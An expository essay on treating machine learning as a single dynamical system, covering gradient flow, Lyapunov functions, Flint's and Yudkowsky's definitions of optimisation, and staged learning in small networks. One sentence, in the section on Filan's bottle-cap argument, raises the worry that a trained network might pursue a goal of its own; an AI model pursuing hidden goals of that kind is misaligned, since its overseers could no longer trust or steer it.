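# Describing learning without a separate optimiser

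## Models, optimisers and dynamical systems

In machine learning, a program gets its behaviour from data rather than from rules written by a programmer. Textbooks usually divide a learning program into a model, which uses adjustable numbers called parameters to turn inputs into outputs, and an optimiser, which changes the parameters until the outputs are good. A second description, borrowed from the mathematics of motion, treats learning as a single system with no separate optimiser. The parameters are a point that moves along a path, and one asks where the point goes and whether anything steadily improves on the way.

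The two descriptions can cover exactly the same training run, so the choice between them may matter little there. It matters more for systems that adapt but whose optimiser is hard to identify.

### The usual four parts

*Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), an open textbook, lists four components of a machine learning problem: the data, a model, an objective function that scores the model, and an algorithm that adjusts the parameters to improve the score. By convention, lower scores are better, and the objective is then called the loss. The textbook defines learning as improving at some task over time. People may disagree about whether a change was an improvement, so the loss is used to decide.

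Software also separates the model from the optimiser. In *torch.optim* (2025), the optimisation package of the widely used library PyTorch, the programmer creates the optimiser as a separate object and gives it the model's parameters. Each pass through the training loop runs the model on an input, compares the output with the target, computes how the loss depends on each parameter, and calls the optimiser's "step" function, which changes the parameters. The programmer can often switch optimisers by editing a single line, without changing the model. *Context Training with Active Information Seeking* (2026) describes the model as a map from an input and a state to a prediction, and the optimiser as a map from a state and a batch of data to a new state.

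The smallest useful example is linear regression with one parameter. The model multiplies its input $x$ by a number $w$. Suppose the data are two points, $(x, y) = (1, 2)$ and $(2, 3)$. No single $w$ fits both, so take as the loss half the average squared error:

$$L(w) = \tfrac{1}{4}\left[(2 - w)^2 + (3 - 2w)^2\right] = 0.05 + 1.25\,(w - 1.6)^2.$$

The best value is $w = 1.6$, where a loss of 0.05 remains. The gradient, which for one parameter is just the derivative, is $2.5w - 4$. Gradient descent moves the parameter a little way against it:

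$$w_{k+1} = w_k - \eta\,(2.5\,w_k - 4).$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, or step size. If $\eta = 0.1$ and $w$ starts at zero, $w$ goes to 0.4, then 0.7, then 0.925. Each step removes a quarter of the remaining distance to 1.6.

### The same update as a dynamical system

Multiplying out the update with $\eta = 0.1$ gives

$$w_{k+1} = 0.75\,w_k + 0.4.$$

This is a dynamical system, which is a set of possible states together with a rule that gives the next state from the present one. The numbers 0.75 and 0.4 combine the effects of the data, the model, the loss and the learning rate. These can't be recovered from the formula, because other data with another learning rate would give the same rule. The temperature of a cup of tea cooling in a room, measured once a minute, also follows a rule of this form. The joint description therefore loses information, and it needs some other advantage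 to justify using it.

Ran (2026), in *Endogenous Regime Switching Driven by Scalar-Irreducible Learning Dynamics*, writes any training procedure in this way, as a map $x_{t+1} = \Phi(x_t)$, and then passes to continuous time. For regression the passage is easy to follow. Rearranging the update gives

$$\frac{w_{k+1} - w_k}{\eta} = 4 - 2.5\,w_k.$$

Now let each step count as an amount $\eta$ of time, so that $t = k\eta$, and make the steps smaller and smaller. The left side turns into a rate of change:

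$$\frac{dw}{dt} = 4 - 2.5\,w, \qquad \text{or in general} \qquad \frac{d\theta}{dt} = -\nabla L(\theta),$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the parameters together. This is gradient flow. The distance from 1.6 shrinks at a rate proportional to itself, so the solution is an exponential, $w(t) = 1.6 + (w(0) - 1.6)\,e^{-2.5t}$. Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, give the exact solution for any number of parameters, with a matrix exponential in place of the ordinary one.

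Conversely, gradient descent is the forward Euler method, one of the most basic ways to approximate a differential equation on a computer. The method finds the direction at the current point, moves straight that way for a short time, then repeats. At time 0.3, the flow from zero has reached 0.844, while gradient descent has reached 0.925 with $\eta = 0.1$ and 0.851 with $\eta = 0.01$. Ali and colleagues state a bound on this gap that is proportional to the step size but grows exponentially with training time. For $\eta = 0.1$ at time 0.3, the bound is 0.22 and the true gap is 0.08. The bound gets looser later, since both paths end at 1.6. It also assumes small steps. With larger steps, gradient descent can stop following the flow, and *An Abstract Lyapunov Control Optimizer* (2024) cites instabilities that occur at common settings and that the continuous theory does not predict.

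### Showing that something improves

In the theory of dynamical systems, the state is everything needed to compute the system's next step. The vector field assigns a velocity to each state; here it is $4 - 2.5w$. The trajectory is the path the state follows over time. A fixed point is a state where the velocity is zero, here $w = 1.6$.

For a neural network nobody can solve the flow as one can for regression. The usual tool is then a Lyapunov function, a scalar function of the state that never rises along the trajectory. It is strict if it falls everywhere except at fixed points. Under gradient flow the loss itself does the job, and the proof is one application of the chain rule, as Weissmann (2026), in *Introduction to stochastic gradient methods*, sets out:

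$$\frac{dL}{dt} = \nabla L \cdot \frac{d\theta}{dt} = -\nabla L \cdot \nabla L = -\|\nabla L\|^2 \le 0.$$

The right side is zero only where the gradient is zero, and those are exactly the fixed points, so the loss is a strict Lyapunov function. In the regression example the loss starts at 3.25 and at first falls at a rate of 16 per unit of time. (The argument survives if a positive-definite matrix multiplies the gradient, as in natural gradient descent.)

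A falling loss does not guarantee that training reaches the minimum, because the gradient also vanishes at maxima and saddle points, and the loss may level off far above its lowest value. The theorem that Weissmann quotes also requires the function to be zero at the fixed point, be positive everywhere else, and grow without limit far away. Under these conditions, every trajectory converges to that point if the function strictly decreases along it. The excess loss $L - 0.05$ in the regression example meets these conditions, but the loss of a neural network generally does not.

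Ran divides learning rules into those for which some smooth scalar $V$ satisfies $dV/dt \le 0$ everywhere and those for which none does. As written, the second class is empty, because a constant $V$ satisfies the inequality for every rule. The division is meaningful only if $V$ must strictly decrease wherever the system is moving.

Even the ordinary version often fails in real training, because most optimisers use a small batch of data at each step. Suppose gradient descent with $\eta = 0.1$ takes the two data points in turn, and $w$ has reached 1.7, which is above the best value for the full data. A step on the first point, whose own best value is 2, moves $w$ up to 1.73, and the loss on the full data rises. The next step, on the second point, brings $w$ down to 1.638, where the loss on the full data is lower than it was at 1.7.

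A looser notion, an improvement condition, is therefore useful. It requires some scalar measure to get better along the trajectory, either at every moment or over a fixed time window. In this example the loss meets this condition with a window of two steps, but only for a while. The parameter ends up alternating between about 1.565 and 1.609, and on the way there the loss rises slightly over a window. The parameter's distance from 1.565 at the end of each pair of steps does shrink in every window, but nobody chose that quantity as the objective. Ran holds that the noise from small batches perturbs the trajectory without removing the underlying order. That is right about the averaged flow, but the parameter does not follow it.

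### Why the joint description always exists

So far the state has been the parameters alone. Many optimisers also keep a memory. The momentum method, for instance, gives the parameter a velocity $v$, which past gradients have built up. In the continuous form that Shiebler (2021), in *Generalized Optimization*, uses, the regression example becomes

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = v, \qquad \frac{dv}{dt} = -v - (2.5\,w - 4).$$

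Starting from rest at zero, $w$ is still moving when it reaches 1.6, so it passes that point and the loss rises again. We can no longer predict the next moment from $w$ alone, but we can from $w$ and $v$ together. There is again a scalar that never rises, but it need not be the loss. Here it is $L + \tfrac{1}{2}v^2$, whose rate of change is $-v^2$. *On the connections between optimization algorithms, Lyapunov functions, and differential equations* (2023) relies on functions of this general kind, which add a quadratic term in the full state to the excess loss.

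The same approach works for every optimiser. The model and the loss compute a gradient from the parameters. The optimiser computes new parameters and a new memory from the gradient, the old parameters and the old memory. Together, these two computations form a single rule that maps the old parameters and memory to the new ones. Shiebler defines an optimiser as a function on such an enlarged space and derives both a discrete and a continuous dynamical system from it.

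Recent work on training stability uses the same enlarged state. *Automatic Stability and Recovery for Neural Network Training* (2026) includes momentum buffers, running estimates of gradient size and learning-rate schedules in the state, and *Riemannian Lyapunov Framework* (2026) separates the velocity from the rest of the memory. Engineers must also save the optimiser's state along with the model's if they want to be able to resume a run after a crash, according to PyTorch's *saving loading models* tutorial.

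The one complication is that data arrive from outside the system. In *Training instability in deep learning follows low-dimensional dynamical principles*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026) let the rule depend on the data at each step, which makes the system non-autonomous, meaning that the rule changes with time. If the data set is fixed, one can remove this dependence by adding the order of the examples, and the current position in that order, to the state.

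An optimiser and the parameters it updates can be described as one dynamical system even if the optimiser raises the loss at every step. The same is true if it scrambles the parameters at random, provided the state includes its random seed. Describing a learning system this way is therefore not a discovery about it. *Training, learning and inference* (2026), which presents a unified dynamics of neural systems, describes training as the evolution of a parameter–optimiser system with state and memory, which is true of every training run. It also claims that the effect of a training action depends jointly on the state that receives it and on the geometry of the update. This claim could have turned out to be false, and the paper tests it on a small language model, an image classifier and a diffusion model (a type of image generator).

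### Three questions for any learning system

What needs asking is what the joint description explains. That breaks down into three questions.

- Is there a separable part that does the updating?
- Is there one scalar that improves along the trajectory?
- What does the single-system description reveal that the two-part description did not?

A practical test for the first is whether someone could replace or switch off the updating part and still have a model that makes predictions. Regression in PyTorch passes easily. It also has a scalar, the loss, which falls at every step if the steps are small and use the full data.

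Even regression is relevant to the third question. Ali and colleagues prove that every point on the gradient flow path from zero exactly minimises the loss plus some penalty on large parameters. In the example, the flow at time 0.3 is at 0.844, the value that minimises the average squared error plus $2.24\,w^2$. Stopping early therefore has the effect of a penalty, although none was written into the loss, and this penalty fades as training goes on. They also show that the flow's expected squared error in estimating the true coefficients is never more than 1.69 times that of ridge regression, a standard method with an explicit penalty, at a matching setting. Both results concern the whole path, which is easy to overlook when one thinks of the optimiser as a way to reach the minimum.

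A learning rule can have a scalar that improves without having an obvious optimiser. Oja's rule, a simple model of how the connections into a neuron strengthen, is an example. It changes each connection using only that connection's input, its present strength and the neuron's output. It has no stated loss, and a synapse could in principle carry it out with no separate program. Ran nevertheless gives a Lyapunov function for its average behaviour. With a single input of average squared size $c$, the rule is $dw/dt = c\,w(1 - w^2)$ and Ran's function is $-\tfrac{1}{2}c\,w^2$. This function falls only while $w$ is between −1 and 1 and rises outside that range, so the claim needs a restriction that Ran leaves out. For one input, $(w^2 - 1)^2$ avoids the restriction, because it falls from any start that is not already a fixed point.

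The opposite combination also occurs. Ran describes a game in which one player adjusts $x$ to lower the product $xy$ while the other adjusts $y$ to raise it. Both use gradient steps that an ordinary optimiser could compute. In continuous time, the pair $(x, y)$ moves in a circle forever. No function of the state can keep falling along the circle, because it returns to its starting value each time the pair completes the circle.

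## A square-root program and a growing tree: optimisation defined for the whole system

The two-player game never settles even though it contains two optimisers, while Oja's rule settles without any obvious optimiser. Such cases suggest defining optimisation by where the whole system ends up, whatever its parts are, as Alex Flint does in *The ground of optimization* (2020). Flint defines an optimising system as one that tends to move from a broad set of starting configurations, the basin of attraction, to a much smaller set of target configurations, even when disturbed on the way. The system has to include both what does the optimising and what is optimised, but the definition doesn't require us to identify which is which.

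Some familiar systems fail this test. If someone moves one of the balls rolling on a billiard table, all the balls come to rest in different places. A satellite that gets a push stays in its new orbit. The two-player game fails as the satellite does, because a push makes the pair $(x, y)$ circle at a new radius.

### Overwriting a number in mid-run

Flint's first example is a short program that finds the square root of two by gradient descent. The objective is $(x^2 - 2)^2$, which is zero when $x$ is $\sqrt{2}$, and the step size is 0.001:

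$$x_{k+1} = x_k - 0.001 \cdot 4x_k\,(x_k^2 - 2).$$

From $x = 1$ the gradient is −4, so the first step gives 1.004. After 100 steps the estimate is about 1.29. Suppose someone pauses the program and overwrites the estimate with 5. The next two values are 4.54 and 4.20, and 100 steps after the interruption the estimate is about 1.56. Near the target each step removes 1.6% of the remaining error, and the program still ends at 1.41421356. Most software does not recover this way. Overwriting a variable that a web server is using will probably crash it or corrupt its answer.

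The recovery has limits that Flint's account omits. Flint says the first guess can be any number, but at 0 the gradient is zero and the program stops there. Small negative guesses lead to $-\sqrt{2}$. A first guess of 20 also leads to the negative root, because the first step lands at −11.84. Beyond about 22.4 in either direction, each step overshoots by more than the last and the estimate diverges. These limits are compatible with the definition, and Flint says elsewhere that every basin has edges.

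The code computes the objective on every pass, but no later line uses the result. The gradient comes from a formula that the programmer worked out beforehand. Deleting the line that computes the objective would leave the estimate's path unchanged, and the objective would still fall along that path.

### A tree, and a robot with a ball

Flint's main example of an optimising system without an optimiser is a tree sealed in a block of soil and air 100 metres on each side. The target set contains every arrangement of the atoms in which the tree has reached full size, whatever the pattern of its branches, and is a tiny fraction of all possible arrangements of those atoms. The basin contains every arrangement with a living tree or a seed in it. If someone cuts off a branch, the tree grows towards a different member of the target set. In many species, though not in most conifers, a new trunk sprouts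 if someone cuts the old one at its base.

A growing tree has no boundary that separates an engine of optimisation from the thing it works on. Natural selection explains why there are trees, but it does not drive the growth of an individual tree. The tree's DNA is a better candidate for the engine, because it stays the same throughout and small changes to it can disable the tree. But Flint points out that each cell has its own copy, so damage to a few copies hardly matters, and that DNA can do nothing without the rest of the cell and the tree's supply of water and energy. The second point is weaker than the first, because a robot's memory can do nothing without a processor and a battery, yet Flint calls the whole robot an engine.

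A system made up of a ball in a valley and a robot does have such a boundary. The ball alone rolls to the bottom from anywhere in the valley unless a barrier stops it. A robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom can lift it over the barrier. The combined system therefore withstands more disturbances to the ball and the valley, but new kinds of damage can disrupt it, such as a cut wire or a single flipped bit in the robot's memory. Some changes to the memory redirect the robot instead of disabling it. If someone reverses a sign in its code, the robot may take the ball to the highest point just as reliably.

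Flint turns these differences into three measures. Robustness is how many ways the system can be disturbed, and by how much, without changing where it tends to go. Duality is how far the system can be separated into an engine that optimises and an object it acts on. Retargetability is whether a microscopic change can give the system a new target while leaving it equally robust. The robot scores highly on duality and retargetability. A ball rolling by itself is not retargetable. A tree falls in between, since changing the shape of its leaves would mean editing the DNA in every cell.

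The square-root program is also strongly dual. It recovers if its estimate is overwritten, but not if its code or settings are. For example, with a step size of 1, the estimates run 1, 5, −455 and soon overflow. The program is retargetable too, because changing the 2 in the gradient formula to a 3 makes it compute $\sqrt{3}$.

Duality gives another way to test whether a learning system has a separable updating part, by disturbing each part in turn and seeing which disturbances the system corrects. In the momentum example, both the parameter and its velocity recover after being overwritten. PyTorch stores the velocity with the optimiser, but by this test it belongs with the parameters, and only the update rule and its settings count as the engine. The test would not single out the engine of a robot that could repair itself, because the engine would recover too.

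### Improbable outcomes, bottle caps and livers

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, had defined optimisation by its result. One takes an agent's ranking of the possible outcomes and finds the fraction that are at least as good as the one that occurred. The optimisation power, in bits, is

$$-\log_2 (\text{fraction of outcomes at least as good}).$$

In a small example from *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), the second best of eight outcomes scores 2 bits. The square-root program stops within about $6 \times 10^{-10}$ of its target, which scores about 33 bits if the possible outcomes are spread evenly from 0 to 10. If they are spread evenly from 0 to 20, the same program scores about 34 bits.

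Flint contrasts this with his own account in two ways. Flint does not assume, as Yudkowsky does, that the mind is distinct from the world it acts on. Flint also looks at whether the system recovers from disturbances, whereas Yudkowsky looks at how improbable the final state is. The second contrast is less sharp than it seems, because Yudkowsky also considers disturbance. He finds it useful to describe something as optimising when we can disturb it and lose track of its intermediate steps but still predict a narrow outcome. For Yudkowsky, though, the usefulness of the description depends partly on the observer, since a mind that could calculate every step would not need it.

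Daniel Filan's *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* (2018) argues against definitions on which a system optimises a quantity if that quantity is much higher than it would be without the system. (Filan uses "optimiser" for anything that optimises, not just for a training algorithm.) A bottle holds its water far more reliably with a cap than without one, but the cap is only a rigid object of a suitable shape. Filan admits that Yudkowsky can answer this example by saying that the shape is the simpler description. That answer is harder to give for Filan's other example, the liver, which is too complicated for a simple description of its shape to replace talk of optimising. Filan's bank balance would be much lower without a working liver, yet it seems wrong to say that the liver optimises the bank balance.

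Flint answers the first example by saying that the cap has no basin larger than its target. Water inside stays inside, but nothing brings back a molecule that has escaped. In the second example, Flint counts a person earning money, together with the surrounding economy, as an optimising system. Flint considers it a mistake to ask whether the liver is the part that optimises, just as it would be to ask whether the planet or the star does the orbiting.

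That reply seems too quick, because one can still ask what a part contributes even if no single part does the optimising. Filan sensibly answers that the liver breaks down toxins and makes proteins. Filan and Flint also want different things from a definition. Filan wants to inspect a program and tell whether it optimises before anyone runs it, because a trained network might turn out to pursue a goal of its own. Flint's definition concerns behaviour under disturbance, so applying it requires running the program unless someone can prove how it will behave. In a later review of the post, Filan knew of no definition that made the inspection he wanted possible.

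### Objections to the definition

Some optimisation has no path for the definition to describe. A program could differentiate $(x^2 - 2)^2$, set the result to zero and solve the equation by algebra. It would never hold a rough estimate that gets better. The same is true of the regression example with the points (1, 2) and (2, 3), where a formula gives the best parameter at once:

$$w = \frac{1 \cdot 2 + 2 \cdot 3}{1^2 + 2^2} = 1.6.$$

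The calculation lacks the robustness that set the first program apart, because the answer will usually be wrong if someone overwrites an intermediate result. A defender can reply that the computer still passes through a series of physical states and ends with the answer in memory, but this doesn't make the calculation robust. It seems better to accept that Flint has defined one kind of optimisation, which works by repeated correction and includes most neural network training.

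A more serious difficulty is that it is unclear what it means for the target set to be smaller than the basin, and whether one configuration fewer is enough. One can also enlarge the basin at will. If the square-root program is given a thousand unused variables and resets them to zero on each pass, it moves from a much larger set of states to the same small target, but it is no better at finding square roots.

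The problem gets worse when we apply the definition to physics, because Flint wants the configurations of a closed system to be arrangements of its atoms. When a ball comes to rest in a valley, its energy becomes heat. At the same total energy, the atoms can be arranged and move in far more ways with the ball at the bottom and the ground slightly warmer than with the ball still on the slope. By this count, the target set is larger than the set of starting points. Flint uses a similar count to deny that the universe is an optimising system, since nearly all its possible configurations are already close to maximum disorder. The ball qualifies only if we count its positions and ignore the heat, which is reasonable but not specified by the definition.

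Many people also find it odd to count a ball in a valley as optimising. Flint does count it, and treats optimisation as a matter of degree, with the ball near the bottom of the scale and the robot higher up. In *Defining optimization*, the research group Dovetail also accepts what it calls "boring optimization" and considers agents more interesting. Dovetail says a system can be optimising without containing an optimiser, and uses "optimiser" only where the optimisation can be traced to a particular region.

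A reviewer commenting beneath Flint's essay objects that the definition adds little to the standard idea of an attractor and leaves out learning. The reviewer argues that the clause about disturbances is redundant, because a system that stays inside its basin when disturbed will still reach the target. This is right when the state includes everything that someone might disturb. The omission of learning is more serious. On the reviewer's account, an agent can steer many different worlds towards a goal without knowing beforehand which one it is in. The square-root program can't do this, and it takes just as long on its second run as on its first. Training a regression model is an optimising system in the same sense, but Flint's definition doesn't require the fitted line to predict well on new data. The training counts as learning because its target comes from data and its result is used on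 other inputs.

### Attempts at measurement

In *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life*, Victoria Krakovna and Ramana Kumar (2021) defined two of Flint's measures exactly for a very simple world. The Game of Life is an infinite grid of cells, each alive or dead, that changes by a fixed rule. A pattern $p$ is robust for a target set $P$ within a set of surroundings $C$ if the grid eventually reaches a state in $P$ whichever surroundings in $C the pattern is placed in. The basin of attraction is the largest $C$ for which this holds. One example is the eater, a pattern that destroys gliders (small moving patterns) when they run into it and then returns to its original form.

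A pattern is retargetable if small changes make it robust for other targets within the same surroundings. Turning a "glider gun", which fires gliders, to face another quarter of the grid makes it robust for a new target. Similarly, a computer built inside the game can produce a new output when someone changes its input. Krakovna and Kumar suspect that retargetability and robustness conflict, because surroundings that can change the input can also redirect the computer. They leave open how to measure the size of a target set or of a change, but suggest cell counts and description complexity as possible measures. They also withdrew their claim that the empty board is an optimising system. They had based it on the board's recovery when a few stray cells appear and die out, but every finite pattern recovers from that.

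Alex Altair (2023), in *Draft: Introduction to optimization*, replaces the target set with an ordering of all the states, and says that a system optimises when it moves up the ordering. This allows for goals with a direction but no end point, such as going ever faster. The amount of optimisation is the gain in Yudkowsky's bits. Suppose the states are the results of three coin flips, ordered by the number of heads. Seven of the eight results have at least one head, so one head scores 0.19 bits. Three heads score 3 bits, so moving from one head to three is a gain of 2.81 bits.

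The drawback is that every trajectory moves up some ordering, since one can write an ordering afterwards to fit it. Altair's *Draft: Inferring minimizers* tries to fix this with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given description, but mostly leaves open how to apply it to trajectories. The square-root program suggests why the idea is attractive. "Closer to $\sqrt{2}$ is better" is a short rule that also predicts what happens after someone overwrites the estimate, whereas an ordering copied from one recorded run is as long as the record and predicts nothing new.

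Bits of this kind ignore how much better one outcome is than another. *Optimisation Measures* (2023) examines whether a measure could account for this by using utilities, which are numerical values for outcomes. It lists six formal requirements. The measure should vary continuously, and it should not change when all the utilities are rescaled or a constant is added to them. It should be zero when expected utility is unchanged, increase with expected utility, and average correctly over mixtures of outcomes. The paper proves that any measure meeting all six requirements is expected utility, shifted and rescaled, so it adds little to utility itself.

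Scott Garrabrant's proposal, which *Optimisation Measures* also describes, drops the averaging requirement. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure the smallest change to the default probabilities that would do at least as well as the action did. If success is 50% likely by default, an action that makes it 90% likely scores 0.74 bits, and one that makes it 99% likely scores 2.33 bits.

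Such measures compare what happened with what would have happened without the optimisation. One can remove the robot and watch the ball, but removing whatever optimises in the tree's case means removing the tree. The comparison therefore brings back the division that Flint's definition was meant to avoid. It can mislead even where the division is clear. If a second robot would take over in the first one's absence, the ball would reach the bottom either way, so the first robot gets no credit for moving it. Filan argues from such cases in *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*.

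A related problem arises in work on language models. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) scores a model's performance on a scale where 0 is a baseline that makes no use of the model's abilities and 1 is what the model would achieve by using them fully. But *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) points out that comparisons with the best a system could do are too permissive when the goal is out of reach. For example, if a mouse can't get any cheese whatever it does, wandering at random matches the best it could do.

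### Finding the space in which a system searches

In all these examples we knew what to watch, such as the estimate or the position of the ball. With an unfamiliar system, the numbers we record may make large, erratic jumps even though the system is taking small steps in some hidden space. Suppose we record a state $s_t$ at each time, and suspect that an unknown transformation gives a hidden state $h_t = \varphi(s_t)$, and that the system lowers some score in this hidden space by gradient descent or another method that uses only nearby information. Can we work out $\varphi$ from enough recorded runs?

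One suggestion is to train an autoencoder, a neural network that translates its input into new coordinates and then reconstructs the input from them. The training would penalise steps of uneven length in the new coordinates, on the theory that a local search usually moves by similar amounts from one moment to the next. This illustrates what a method might look like, and nobody has shown that it works.

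The square-root program exposes a weakness in it. For estimates between 0 and $\sqrt{2}$, consider the coordinate

$$z = \ln\left(\frac{2}{x^2} - 1\right).$$

Each step changes $z$ by almost exactly −0.016, whereas the steps in $x$ shrink towards zero. The penalty would therefore favour $z$, although the program calculates with $x$ and the target is infinitely far away in $z$. Systems can also move evenly without optimising. In continuous time, the two-player game moves round its circle at constant speed, and neither player makes a lasting gain.

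Disturbing the system would tell these two cases apart, since the estimate returns to $\sqrt{2}$ while the game stays on its new circle. But it would not reveal the search space, because someone who recorded $x^3$ instead of $x$ would see the same recovery, with the target at 2.83 instead of 1.41.

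## A two-weight network and a small transformer: learning in stages

Flint's definition depends on where a system ends up and leaves out the path it takes to get there. That path determines what a network learns first and which of several equally good solutions it reaches. Nobody can calculate the path for most networks, but a network with only two weights can be solved exactly, and it shows how learning can happen in stages.

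### Two weights in a row

The network multiplies its input by a weight $a$, then multiplies the result by a second weight $b$. Suppose the correct output is always $s$ times the input, with $s$ positive, and the inputs have an average squared size of 1. The loss is then

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(s - ab)^2.$$

A single weight equal to $ab$ would compute the same function, so the second weight doesn't let the network do anything new. It does change how the network learns. Under gradient flow,

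$$\frac{da}{dt} = b\,(s - ab), \qquad \frac{db}{dt} = a\,(s - ab).$$

Each weight moves at a speed proportional to the other. When both are tiny, learning is slow however large the error is.

Multiplying the first equation by $2a$ and the second by $2b$ makes their right sides identical. The left sides are then the rates of change of $a^2$ and $b^2$, so the difference $a^2 - b^2$ keeps its starting value. It is a conserved quantity, like the energy of a frictionless pendulum.

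The output depends only on the product $u = ab$, which changes at the rate $(a^2 + b^2)(s - u)$. If the weights start equal and positive, the conserved quantity is zero and they stay equal. Then $a^2 + b^2 = 2u$, and

$$\frac{du}{dt} = 2u\,(s - u).$$

This is the logistic equation, which also describes a population that grows exponentially until it nears the limit of its food supply. Starting from $u_0$, the product reaches half its target at

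$$t = \frac{1}{2s}\ln\frac{s - u_0}{u_0}.$$

With $u_0 = 0.001$, this gives $t = 1.33$ for $s = 3$ and $t = 3.45$ for $s = 1$, so the network learns the stronger signal first. By contrast, a network with a single weight starting from zero reaches half its target at $t = 0.69$ whatever the value of $s$.

With two such pairs of weights, one learning a signal of strength 3 and the other a signal of strength 1, the total loss starts at almost 5. By $t = 2.1$ the first pair has reached 99% of its target and the second only 6%. The loss is then about 0.44, nearly all of it from the weak signal, and it falls slowly until the second pair starts growing quickly. Smaller starting weights make this slow period longer. If both products start at one millionth, the pairs reach half their targets at $t = 2.49$ and $t = 6.91$, and the gap between those times doubles.

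During the pause the network is close to a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but the loss still falls in some directions. The starting point is close to another, at $a = b = 0$. From there the loss falls if the weights grow with the same sign and rises if they grow with opposite signs. (A pair that starts with $b = -a$ slides into the saddle and never learns.)

The loss is a strict Lyapunov function here, as it is under every gradient flow. It would fall even if the network learned both signals at once, so we have to solve for the trajectory to deduce the stages.

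### From two weights to deeper networks

This analysis comes from *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013), which studies deep linear networks. Each neuron in these networks outputs only a weighted sum of its inputs, so all the layers together amount to one matrix. Any matrix splits into independent modes, each of which turns one pattern of inputs into one pattern of outputs, with a strength given by its singular value $s$. If the inputs are uncorrelated and equally variable, and the starting weights line up with the modes, each mode of a network with one hidden layer behaves like a separate two-weight network. Learning a mode takes time roughly proportional to $1/s$.

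Saxe and colleagues also traced the conserved quantity to a symmetry, since doubling $a$ and halving $b$ leaves the loss unchanged. In simulations, networks with small random weights followed the formula closely, although their modes interfere with one another at first. A network of nonlinear neurons also followed it closely on the same task, but Saxe and colleagues warned that this agreement probably depends on the problem. *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* (2026) credits Fukumizu with an earlier exact solution, in 1998, for layers that start out balanced, which is the matrix version of $a^2 = b^2$.

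*Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (2026) describes the staircase precisely in the limit where the starting size $\rho$ of the modes shrinks to zero. If we count time in units of $\ln(1/\rho)$, a mode of strength $s$ switches on at time $1/(2s)$, which is one sixth for $s = 3$ and one half for $s = 1$. Between these times, the network computes the best approximation to the target using only the modes learned so far. *The Accuracy Well* (2026) adds that the predictions of deep linear networks go through a further stage before the known ones.

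Nonlinear networks are much harder to analyse. The broadest account is *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025). It begins with the fact that a wide network can compute the same function as a narrower one, for example when two of its neurons have identical weights. Under gradient flow those neurons stay identical, because they receive identical gradients. The best solution for the narrower network is also a fixed point of the wide one, and usually a saddle. A trajectory that starts near such weights approaches the saddle, stays near it for a while, and leaves as another neuron comes into use.

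The units a network adds depend on its design. A linear network adds modes, and a convolutional network, common in image recognition, adds filters. A network of ReLU neurons, which output zero for negative inputs, adds kinks to the graph of its output. Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, contain attention heads, which carry information from earlier words to later ones. A simplified transformer learns one head at a time.

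Zhang and colleagues found two causes for the order. In linear networks it comes from the data, because strong modes grow faster, and in simplified attention it comes from small differences between the heads at the start. A toy equation for growth in attention is $dv/dt = v^2$. If two heads start at 0.010 and 0.009, the first reaches 1 at $t = 99$, when the second is still at 0.08. Making all the signals equally strong should therefore remove the intermediate pauses in a linear network but only shorten them in attention, and this happened in simulations. Under the theory, some networks, including those with large random starting weights, shouldn't generally learn in stages.

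The proofs still cover much less than the observations. Zhang and colleagues analyse the motion only in two-layer networks, and partly by heuristic argument. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) listed the full sequence of saddles, especially in deeper networks, as an open problem. Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2026), in *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, proved part of the first step, the escape from the saddle at zero. In the best escape direction, the strongest mode of layer $\ell$ is at least $\ell^{1/4}$ times as strong as any other, so at least twice as strong at layer 16.

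### How the starting point selects the solution

Every pair of weights with $ab = s$ has zero loss, so the two-weight network has a curve of solutions. The conserved quantity determines which one training reaches. For $s = 3$, tiny equal weights end at 1.73 each, while weights that start at 2 and 0 end at 2.37 and 1.27. These solutions all compute the same function, but in a slightly larger network the starting point can also change which function the network learns.

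A network has two inputs, each with its own pair of equal weights, and its output is $u_1x_1 + u_2x_2$. It is trained on a single example with inputs 2 and 1 and target 2. Infinitely many choices of $u_1$ and $u_2$ fit this example perfectly. Because the first input is twice as large, the logarithm of $u_1$ grows exactly twice as fast as that of $u_2$, and this is enough to calculate where training ends.

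| Network and starting point | Final $u_1$ | Final $u_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Two weights per input, products start at 0.001 | 0.98 | 0.03 |
| Two weights per input, products start at 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| One weight per input, starting at zero | 0.80 | 0.40 |

All three networks have zero loss on the training example, but they predict 0.03, 0.59 and 0.40 when the first input is 0 and the second is 1. The first network nearly ignores the second input, although the loss doesn't reward this. Researchers call this kind of preference among equally good solutions implicit bias.

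Ali and colleagues found a related penalty in early stopping, but it fades as training continues, whereas the penalty in the table remains however long training lasts.

### What finite steps and noisy batches do

*On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (2026) reserves the name "conservation law" for a quantity that stays constant for every data set and every starting point. The difference $a^2 - b^2$ qualifies, because $s$ dropped out of the calculation. It does depend on the continuous flow, though. For one step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$, a little algebra gives

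$$a_{k+1}^2 - b_{k+1}^2 = \left(1 - \eta^2 r_k^2\right)\left(a_k^2 - b_k^2\right), \qquad r_k = s - a_k b_k.$$

Weights that start equal stay exactly equal. Otherwise, the difference between their squares shrinks slightly at each step until the error $r_k$ is gone. If the weights start at 2 and 0, this difference falls from 4 to 3.96 with $\eta = 0.01$, and to 3.48 with $\eta = 0.1$.

For larger networks, *Transformative or Conservative?* (2025) proves a similar result for training on random batches. The error in a conserved quantity grows at most in proportion to the squared step size times the number of steps, and it stays bounded if the steps shrink fast enough. The proof assumes that gradients stay bounded, which is not generally true of deep networks. *Conservation Laws for Modern Neural Architectures* (2026) tested the idea on small image and text data sets with full batches, and found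 that conserved quantities drifted far less than other quantities. Some conservation laws fail when the steps are large enough to make training oscillate. *Symmetry Breaking at the Edge of Stability via Central Flow Analysis* (2026) investigates which ones fail.

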